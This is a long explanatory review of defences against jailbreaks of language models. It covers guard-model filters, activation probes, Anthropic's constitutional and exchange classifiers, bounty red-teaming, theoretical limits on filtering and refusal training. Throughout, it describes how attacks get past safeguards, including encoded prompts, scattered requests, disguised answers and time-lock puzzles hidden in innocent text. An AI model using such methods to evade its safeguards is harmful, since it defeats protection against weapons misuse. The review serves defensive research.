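Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all offer ready-made filters. Many such filters are guard models, which are language models, usually small, trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. Because they learn from meaning as well as surface patterns, they can recognise a harmful request in fluent prose. They rely on new attacks resembling the training examples. According to *DoubtProbe*, guard models therefore tend to lag behind new kinds of attack, and training them to cover more of these can make them more likely to flag harmless questions.

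In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) ran 1,097 published jailbreak prompts through two guard models. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let 34% of them through, and Google's ShieldGemma, a quarter of the size, let 79% through. When the researchers disguised the prompts with simple encodings, up to 88% passed Llama Guard and up to 92% passed ShieldGemma. A prompt that passes a filter may not get a harmful answer, because the main model may refuse it or fail to decode it.

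Some filters use the main model's internal activations as it processes the question, which gives them more information than the text alone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, argue that these detectors still assume a fixed boundary between attacks and harmless questions. They tested this with adaptive attacks by an attacker with full access to both the model and the detector. One detector caught almost none of them, and 78% of attacks on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna escaped it and got a harmful answer. An attacker with only a customer's access could not run these attacks directly, so these figures are a worst case.

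Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that tracks how a question's closest neighbours change from one layer of the model to the next. It still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. They set it to flag 5% of harmless questions, which would be far too many for a popular service. They also show that alarming words cause false positives in older detectors, although one question they treat as harmless, a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for, is dual-use.

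### The 2026 audit

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested how well input-side defences work against attacks written in fluent language, which contain no odd string to detect. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, including role play and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources, and used them to test six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes and what pattern they expected if the attacks violated that assumption. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

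Five of the defences faced single prompts. (The sixth monitors whole conversations and faced attacks spread over several turns.) These are the attack success rates in per cent, as an average for all six models and for the two most vulnerable ones:

| Defence | What it assumes about the attack | All six | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3 | 24 | 56 |
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks it | 15.2 | 38 | 49 |
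| Erase-and-check | It is a short string at the end | 13.2 | 20 | 43 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hiding and refilling words removes it | 10.7 | 36 | 28 |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording removes it | 16.0 | 32 | 62.5 |
| Perplexity filter | It looks statistically odd | 11.5 | 11 | 52 |

The other four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, and their success rates never rose above 11% with one.

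The failures mostly followed the predicted patterns. Changing a few characters does not alter a role-play scenario's meaning, a faithful paraphrase keeps the harmful request, and a model that fills in hidden words tends to restore the scenario. Erase-and-check had the same average success rate, 13.2%, whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which fits the prediction that no particular part of the text is responsible for the attack. This result is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' guarantee, which covers only short added strings. The perplexity detector raised no alarms in 3,000 checks because the attacks were at least as fluent as ordinary questions.

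Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe, since 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence did worse than the model alone. Some of this must be noise, because a filter that can only block questions cannot turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Yet the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 5% for Gemma 4 behind the perplexity filter, and from 0% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1 behind erase-and-check. If results vary that much for reasons other than the defence, many of the smaller differences in the table mean little.

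The increase for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%, may have occurred because the altered text no longer triggered the refusals that the model learned in training. It could also be chance, since the p-value is about 0.03 with no correction for the 30 comparisons. The strongest evidence of any effect is for Granite's improvement under self-denoised smoothing, a drop from 56% to 28%. About 7% of the runs with that defence ended in errors, too few to explain a drop of this size.

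The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. For single prompts, an operator would do better with one of the four resistant models and no filter than with Granite and any of the five filters. The attackers did not know which defence they faced, and attackers who did would presumably do better. The audit did not measure false refusals on ordinary questions, and it did not test trained guard models, which are the most common commercial filters.

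### Why filtering by meaning is undecidable

A better filter might classify a question by its meaning and ignore how it looks. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that this is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can classify every question correctly.

Their argument relies on the fact that a question can contain a computer program, so whether the question is harmful may depend on what the program does. According to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs are harmful and others are not, so no filter can correctly sort all of them by their behaviour.

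Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because it concerns machines with unlimited memory, while real computers have limited memory and real questions have a maximum length. They argue that checking the behaviour of programs is hard in practice too, citing the long struggle to detect computer viruses.

Undecidability rules out only a filter that never misses a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one, and no operator expects to have such a filter. A filter can avoid every miss by blocking all programs that it cannot prove harmless, but it will then block many harmless ones. The theorem also does not determine how often a filter must be wrong, and a filter that fails only on very unusual programs would be good enough for most purposes.

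### Why a weak filter cannot catch everything

A later argument applies to questions of limited length. A filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, because a large one would be slow and expensive. In principle, an attacker could therefore hide a request in a form that the model has time to decipher and the filter does not. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper that tested the two guard models, turns this idea into a theorem.

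The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until the solver has done a set amount of computing. In the best-known version, the solver takes a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so more processors do not help. Whoever sets the puzzle knows the two prime numbers whose product is *n* and can use them to find the answer quickly.

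Ball and colleagues show that an attacker can hide such a puzzle in the random choices that a language model makes when it writes an innocent prompt. The result reads like any other innocent prompt. The theorem says that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of generating attack prompts such that:

- the attack prompts make that model produce harmful output, and
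- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from innocent ones, if time-lock puzzles exist.

Greg Gluch, one of the paper's authors, told Quanta Magazine that the work began with the question of whether people can align language models from the outside without understanding how they work inside. The magazine reports that they cannot, and that this should hold for any filter and any future technology. How far this holds depends on the theorem's premises.

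The existence of time-lock puzzles is the least doubtful of these. Nobody has proved that they exist, but cryptographers have studied repeated squaring for decades without finding a general shortcut. A quantum computer could break puzzles based on repeated squaring, but may not be able to break some others.

Real filters also use less computing time than the model, but the formal theorem requires a very large gap. It covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, where ε is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the filter would have to run for far fewer than a million steps. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing time. Such a filter still could not finish a puzzle that requires the model's full running time, so the underlying idea may apply anyway.

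The most questionable premise is the choice of model. The theorem shows only that filtering fails for at least one model, and the one in the proof has a special routine that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the message inside. The 2025 version acknowledges that this behaviour is contrived. Ball and colleagues answer in the 2026 version that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so a single exception is enough. This is a good reply for a regulator that has to check models it knows little about, but it has less force for developers, who train their own models and have no reason to build in such a routine.

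Real models have a weaker version of this ability. In October 2025, researchers led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley disguised requests with a simple code. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did not decipher the requests, but the models did and answered them. Unlike the prompts in the theorem, these do not look innocent. An operator could have the filter decode common disguises or block text it can't read, though this would inconvenience some people with a legitimate reason to send encoded text. So far, the attack that no fast filter can notice works only on a model built for the purpose, and a filter could in principle notice the attacks that work on real models.

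Ball and colleagues also consider filters that edit the question instead of blocking it. An edit could destroy the hidden puzzle, but they show that the attack survives any edits that a hidden watermark in the text could survive. A paraphrase thorough enough to remove such a watermark might therefore still work as a defence.

The theorem leaves several other options open. An operator could use a filter with as much computing power as the model, which might roughly double the computing needed for each answer. Ball and colleagues object that the operator would then have to work out how to align the filter itself. That problem is serious if the main danger is a deceptive machine, but less so if the danger is a dishonest user and the operator has good reason to trust the filter. The operator could also rely on the model's own judgement, since the model has to understand a request to carry it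 out.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest the more drastic solution of accepting only inputs from a list approved in advance. This avoids the undecidability problem, because checking whether a question is on a list is easy. It also removes the variety of innocent prompts that the other theorem depends on, so an attacker has almost no way to hide a message. A pharmacy could run an oracle that answers a few thousand approved questions about its medicines, but a general chat model would lose most of its usefulness under this restriction.

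## Classifying the question and the answer together

Operators of general chat models cannot restrict users to a list of approved questions, but they can check the model's answers as well as the users' questions. A check on the answer can look for the harmful content itself, and it may catch a disguised request that the model deciphered but the question filter did not. This works only if the checker can read the answer, and attackers have learned to get answers in forms it cannot read. Anthropic therefore moved to exchange classifiers, which assess the question and answer together while the model is writing the answer. The company has published more about such systems than anyone else, and it ran or paid for most of the tests described below.

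### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues described the first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid content on purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers block too many harmless questions.

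The researchers then used a language model to turn the rules into training data. The model, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, wrote questions in every category and answered them. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added harmless questions from contractors rather than customers. When a new threat appears, a developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain without waiting for examples from real attackers.

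The system had two classifiers. One read the question before the model answered. The other read only the answer, and after each token it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. Chat services show users each answer while the model is still writing it, so a check that ran only at the end would either delay every answer or come too late.

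The best-known figures from this work belong to two versions of the system, the first of which was a prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, of whom 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to all ten of their test questions about weapons. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying (the central estimate is 4,720), and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product.

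The second version had smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, but this figure is rough, since it amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the increase was not statistically significant. It also raised the amount of computing needed by 23.7%. This version covered only chemical weapons, and in the paper it was tested only against automated attacks. Anthropic reports that 4.4% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers.

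Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of the participants' prompts to estimate how much each part of the prototype contributed. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The initial 16% is low, probably because many participants trying to get past the classifiers had changed the meaning of their questions so much that even a fully compliant model no longer gave them what they wanted.

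Across all their reports, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all the details for a ten-step process would be about 0.6% (0.6^10). Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind as an illustration and warn that it is not a precise estimate. One reason is that the steps are unlikely to be equally hard. More than 30 reports got past the defences on the easiest question, and only four did on the hardest.

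### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anybody to attack it. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. It called another participant's method borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to supply parts of one answer itself.

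Anthropic points out that two features of the demonstration made the attackers' task easier. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have investigated users who kept setting them off and fixed the weaknesses those users found. Even so, the prototype had survived two months of testing and this more practical version lasted less than a week, which shows how much a failure to break a system depends on the number and skill of the people who try.

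### Two weaknesses of separate checks

Later tests of this design revealed two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues call them reconstruction and obfuscation. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request across a long, otherwise innocent input, so that no part of it looks suspicious, and has the model put the pieces together. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to write its answer in terms that seem harmless on their own. A reader who has the question can work out what the terms stand for, but the output classifier did not have the question.

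An exchange classifier first checks the question alone, as an input filter does. As the model writes, the classifier repeatedly checks the question together with everything written so far. This helps against scattered requests because the model often reassembles the pieces at the start of its answer, and the reassembled text resembles the coded messages that the classifier learned to block in training. It helps against disguised answers because the key to the disguise is usually in the question. Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing input classifier on the whole exchange, so they did not need to train a new kind of classifier.

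They then paid testers to attack the old design and the exchange classifier, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is a little under half the old rate per query. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

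However, the exchange classifier increased the compute needed for the safeguards by about 50%, because it used a larger model than the very small one that checked answers in the old design.

### The 2026 system, step by step

Most exchanges are plainly harmless, so running a computationally intensive classifier on all of them wastes computing power. The system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 is a cascade in which a very lightweight check runs on every exchange and a computationally intensive one runs only on those the first check flags. The first check can raise many false alarms because each one only uses some extra computing time and the user never notices it.

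#### The linear probe

The cheap check is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to work out the next token. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*z_t* = *W* · *ψ_t* + *b*,

where *ψ_t* contains the activations from all layers at token *t*, and training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. A standard function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), converts the score into a probability of harm. A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 3 means about 95% and a score of −3 about 5%.

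The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Another reason to use activations is that the probe does not have to decipher a request itself, because it works on what the model has already computed. A small external filter may be unable to decipher a request that the protected model can, which is the basis of the theoretical limit on filters. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. That is plausible for an attacker with only a customer's access, although some older activation-based detectors failed badly against attackers who could see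 inside the model.

#### Averaging over 16 tokens

A single token can produce a high score by chance. During training, the probe's score at each point is therefore the average over the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄_t* = (*z_t* + *z_(t−1)* + … + *z_(t−15)*) / 16.

Suppose 15 of the 16 tokens score −4 and the other scores 20. The score of 20 alone would give a probability of harm close to 100%, but the average is −2.5, which corresponds to about 8%, so the answer continues. Harmful content should produce high scores for many tokens in a row. When Cunningham and colleagues tried different window sizes, about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

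In deployment, the system instead uses a running average that gives each new score a fixed weight and older scores gradually less weight. It therefore stores only one number per conversation, rather than the last 16 scores.

#### The softmax-weighted loss

Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. This is a problem for any exchange that begins innocently. Two conversations might open with the same general chemistry before one turns to making a weapon and the other to homework. An ordinary training method compares every token's score with the final label, so the shared opening would count as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, and the probe could do no better than score it 50%. A probe that gives ordinary chemistry 50% is of little use for deciding when to stop an answer.

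Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by counting some tokens more than others. A "loss" is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and theirs is

*L* = Σ *w_t* × *ℓ*(*y*, σ(*z̄_t*)), with *w_t* = exp(*z̄_t*/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄_s*/τ),

where *y* is the label, *ℓ* is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and the second sum runs over all the positions *s* in the exchange. The number τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and they set it to 1.

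For example, suppose an exchange has three positions with average scores of −4, −4 and 3, which give weights of about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. If the exchange is harmful, the two low scores at the start add almost nothing to the penalty, so the probe can correctly treat the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a confident mistake that carries nearly all the weight, and the penalty is heavy.

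The penalty should depend mostly on the highest score. When a classifier checks an answer as the model writes it, a single alarm ends the answer, even if the score at every other token is low. A low score early in a harmful exchange does no damage as long as the score rises in time.

In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, averaging and weighting each reduced the number of attacks a probe missed, and using both worked best. The best probe, which used all the model's layers, missed about 1.4% of attacks and came close to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attacks were old, and none had been designed to fool a probe.

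#### Escalation and the final score

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this happened to about 5.5% of exchanges. The system ran in the background that month, so it recorded refusals but did not block users' exchanges. It would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, so more than 99% of those the probe flagged would have gone ahead as normal.

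The second stage does not overrule the first. The final score combines both:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

For instance, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the combined score is 1.55. Whether either score leads to a refusal depends on the threshold.

The combination beats either part alone because the two make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers of different sizes. Adding the probe also improved results far more than adding a second external classifier. An attacker has to use the same prompt to fool both a model that reads the text and a probe that uses the activations of the model under attack. The exact weights are not critical, since Cunningham and colleagues found that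 a plain average did nearly as well.

### How four versions compare

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in turn. After the single exchange classifier and before the final system, they tested a cascade with two external classifiers and no probe.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
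| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in compute. In the cascade without a probe, the first stage had to run on everything and used about 77% of the total compute, so replacing it with a probe that needs almost none removed most of the computation. Anthropic says the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

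The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the rebuilt version of the old design in the 2026 comparison. The larger drop Anthropic reports, 87%, is relative to the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 paper. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The evidence on robustness rests on very few events. Testers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old design and the final system together. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, the final system would have one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time by chance. The evidence for judging the exchange as a whole is stronger. The three exchange-based systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result that good would occur less than 5% of the time if they were no better than the old design. Even this calculation treats queries as independent,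 although one skilled tester can account for several discoveries.

The tests differed in other ways. The four systems protected three different models. For the later two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced half of the questions, and gave testers sample questions with the marking schemes. These changes should have helped the attackers and probably make the later systems look slightly worse than they are.

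Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and discovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. None got past the system on all eight questions. The preceding version, the two-stage cascade, gives reason for caution. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for it either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reward of $35,000 buys a limited amount of expert time, and a state weapons programme could spend much more.

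### The jailbreak tax

Attacks that disguise a request usually make the model's task harder. The model has to decode the question and write in an unnatural form while working out the answer. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the jailbreak tax.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how accuracy changed under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

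A loss of accuracy as large as the one in the first attack would protect people almost as well as a refusal, and perhaps better, because a novice following the instructions would not know which of them were wrong. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that others may reduce accuracy even less, and Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find such attacks.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured how much accuracy each model lost on five scientific benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of presenting the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average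 of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%.

Much of the difference comes from decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and the weaker models often failed to work out what the question was. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The same attacks therefore reduce performance less as models improve. The tested models are no longer the strongest available, so the jailbreak tax on current ones may well be lower.

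Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands a lot of reasoning, but by only 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 fell by 40% under a subset of the jailbreaks. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the damage to a long set of laboratory instructions, where one early mistake can ruin everything after it.

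Zhu and colleagues also found that automated attacks can evade deployed classifiers while reducing the model's accuracy by less than 5%. They recommend that a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbroken models being much less capable. The finding also limits what can be concluded from the low discovery rates in the comparison above, because those rates measure how often people find a weakness by hand.

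### What happened in deployment

Anthropic's later products show how much the refusal rate depends on where the company sets the boundary. Anthropic said in its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of triggering a safeguard, about 5% of 50-exchange sessions would trigger one. The new safeguards also covered more subjects, and Anthropic had deliberately set them to be cautious.

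Researchers at Amazon found a way of asking that got past Fable 5's safeguards, leading it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days and that Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure covers one known method, so it provides little evidence of how well the classifier would block methods that nobody has reported yet.

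Retraining can also make a classifier less restrictive. To reduce the number of harmless biology questions that Fable 5 diverted, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and trained a new classifier on examples generated from the revised rules. As a deliberate safety margin, the new classifier still blocks some questions that are very probably harmless. Anthropic can only narrow this margin safely as the classifier gets better at telling neighbouring topics apart.

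The next model also got narrower safeguards for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of the company's coding tool should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Anthropic tested the safeguards itself and had two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan test them. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which leaves open whether anyone found less serious ones.

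When the safeguards block a request to Fable 5.1, a weaker model takes over, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. This is safe only if the weaker model could not cause serious harm by answering the same question.

#### When the classifier is not running

During tests of the 2025 prototype, one report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded more generally that mistakes in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

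A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for 11 months the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover these chats. The users were contractors rather than anonymous members of the public, which presumably reduced the danger. But the published refusal and vulnerability rates apply only to traffic that passes through the classifiers, so an operator has to check separately that all traffic does.

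#### Asking the model afterwards

Anthropic has since added a check that runs after the answer is complete. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, append a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. The model outputs the type of harm, if any, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and generates only a few more tokens. The check also uses the full ability of the main model, so it should improve as models do.

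On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, which is 20 times the share of traffic that the January system refused (0.05%). That rate would be far too high for blocking answers, but it can be acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine more closely. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not account for any harm that both missed. Anthropic says that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified. A prompt that misleads the model while it answers may also mislead it when it assesses the conversation, and an attacker who knows about the assessment can try to prepare for it.

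## Training the model itself to resist

A classifier does not change the model it protects, so if a harmful question gets past the classifier, the only remaining defence is the model's own training. Developers train models to refuse harmful questions, try to make those refusals hold under attack, and try to remove dangerous knowledge so that an attacker who gets past the refusals has nothing to extract. A model can do well on one of these aims and badly on another. For example, it may refuse every plain request for a dangerous recipe but still contain the information needed to produce it.

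### Refusal training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, some of them dangerous. The developer then trains the model further, or fine-tunes it, on harmful questions paired with refusals or safe alternatives. According to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), this refusal training blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks but also makes the model refuse some harmless ones.

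That figure depends heavily on the wording of the prompts. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and produced a blunt version of each, a direct version and one that only implied its aim. AI judges and human annotators checked that the aim stayed the same. Karne then gave every version to Google's open model Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests (1.9%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 340 of the indirect ones (52.6%).

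To check whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer, Karne graded the answers as replies to the original requests. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, 297 drew at least one answer that two automatic graders both rated harmful. The model's activations also changed with the wording. On a harmfulness scale that Karne derived from them, the requests the model answered scored far lower than those it refused. Separate filters had much the same weakness, and the best of the four text filters tested let 153 of the 344 requests through.

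*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two causes for failures like these, and researchers still use both. One is competing objectives. Developers train models to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more languages, styles and formats than refusal training does, so a model may understand a question in a form that its refusal training did not cover. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that refusals learned in chat also do not always carry over when a model controls a robot.

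Refusal training can also teach models to refuse harmless wording that appears in harmful training questions. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the harmful parts of such questions and found that models had learned to refuse much of what remained, including ordinary requests for help. When the researchers reworded the remaining text to be less like the training questions, the models refused it less often. This habit would explain why models refuse harmless questions that resemble the training examples and answer harmful ones that don't.

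Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found a similar problem in the refusals. When they gave Llama 3 8B 1,000 harmful instructions, half of its replies began with the same few words. They then trained a model to answer harmful questions with a stock refusal and, separately, with an unrelated sentence. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. This suggests that the model had learned to produce a fixed string when a question looked harmful, which requires very little understanding of the question.

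Models can easily lose the habit of refusing. After training on stock refusals, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 24% of harmful requests, and further training for other purposes raised that to 87%. Zhang and colleagues had better results with refusals that explained what was wrong with the particular request, but the rate still rose from 11% to 70%. These are small models with light safety training, so the exact figures are weak evidence about commercial products. Still, whenever a developer keeps training a model for other purposes after teaching it to refuse, the new training may weaken the refusals.

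### Adversarial training

To make refusals hold under attack, developers can attack the model during training. Researchers write this as a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*θ*; *x* + *δ*) ].

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *x* is a harmful question, *δ* is a change to the question, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. The loss *L* is high when the model gives a harmful answer, and E is the average over the training questions. Training alternates between an inner step, which searches for the allowed change that gives the highest loss, and an outer step, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

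The method comes from image recognition, where the allowed changes are easy to define. If no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, a picture of a cat still looks like a cat. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) writes the equivalent condition for text as *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε*, where *d* measures how far the changed text *x*′ is from the original *x* and *ε* is the limit. Choosing *d* is difficult because the number of words changed doesn't show how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses its meaning, while translating the sentence into Welsh changes every word and keeps its meaning. A measure that counts changed words would therefore allow the first change and forbid the second, the opposite of what a defender wants. Measuring meaning instead would require a way to judge it that attackers could not fool, and a developer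 who had one could use it as the filter.

The search is also difficult. A program can make a pixel 1% brighter, but it can only change text by trying whole substitutions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner step for text as a hard combinatorial problem. One well-known attack program tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a single string of 20 tokens. Repeating this for every training example would be extremely slow.

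Many recent methods therefore change numbers instead of words. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and continuous adversarial training adds *δ* to those numbers. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use the loss

*L* = log *p*(harmful answer | *x* + *δ*) − log *p*(refusal | *x* + *δ*).

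If the worst change gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.2 and the refusal a probability of 0.1, the loss is log 2, or about 0.7. Training that changes these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.5 lowers the loss to about −3.9. A second term penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless questions, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by refusing everything.

This approach does not require changes to preserve a question's meaning, so it avoids having to define which changes are allowed. Hu and colleagues limit the number of search steps but not the size of *δ*, and the altered embeddings need not correspond to any words. This greatly reduces the computation needed for the search, but it trains the model against attacks that nobody could type.

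### Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

Two methods that became prominent in 2024 work deeper inside the model. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations in the model's inner layers, again searching for the disturbance that best brings out harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. This is meant to expose harmful behaviour for which nobody has yet found a prompt. The version used in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the activations at six layers and takes four search steps before each update to the weights.

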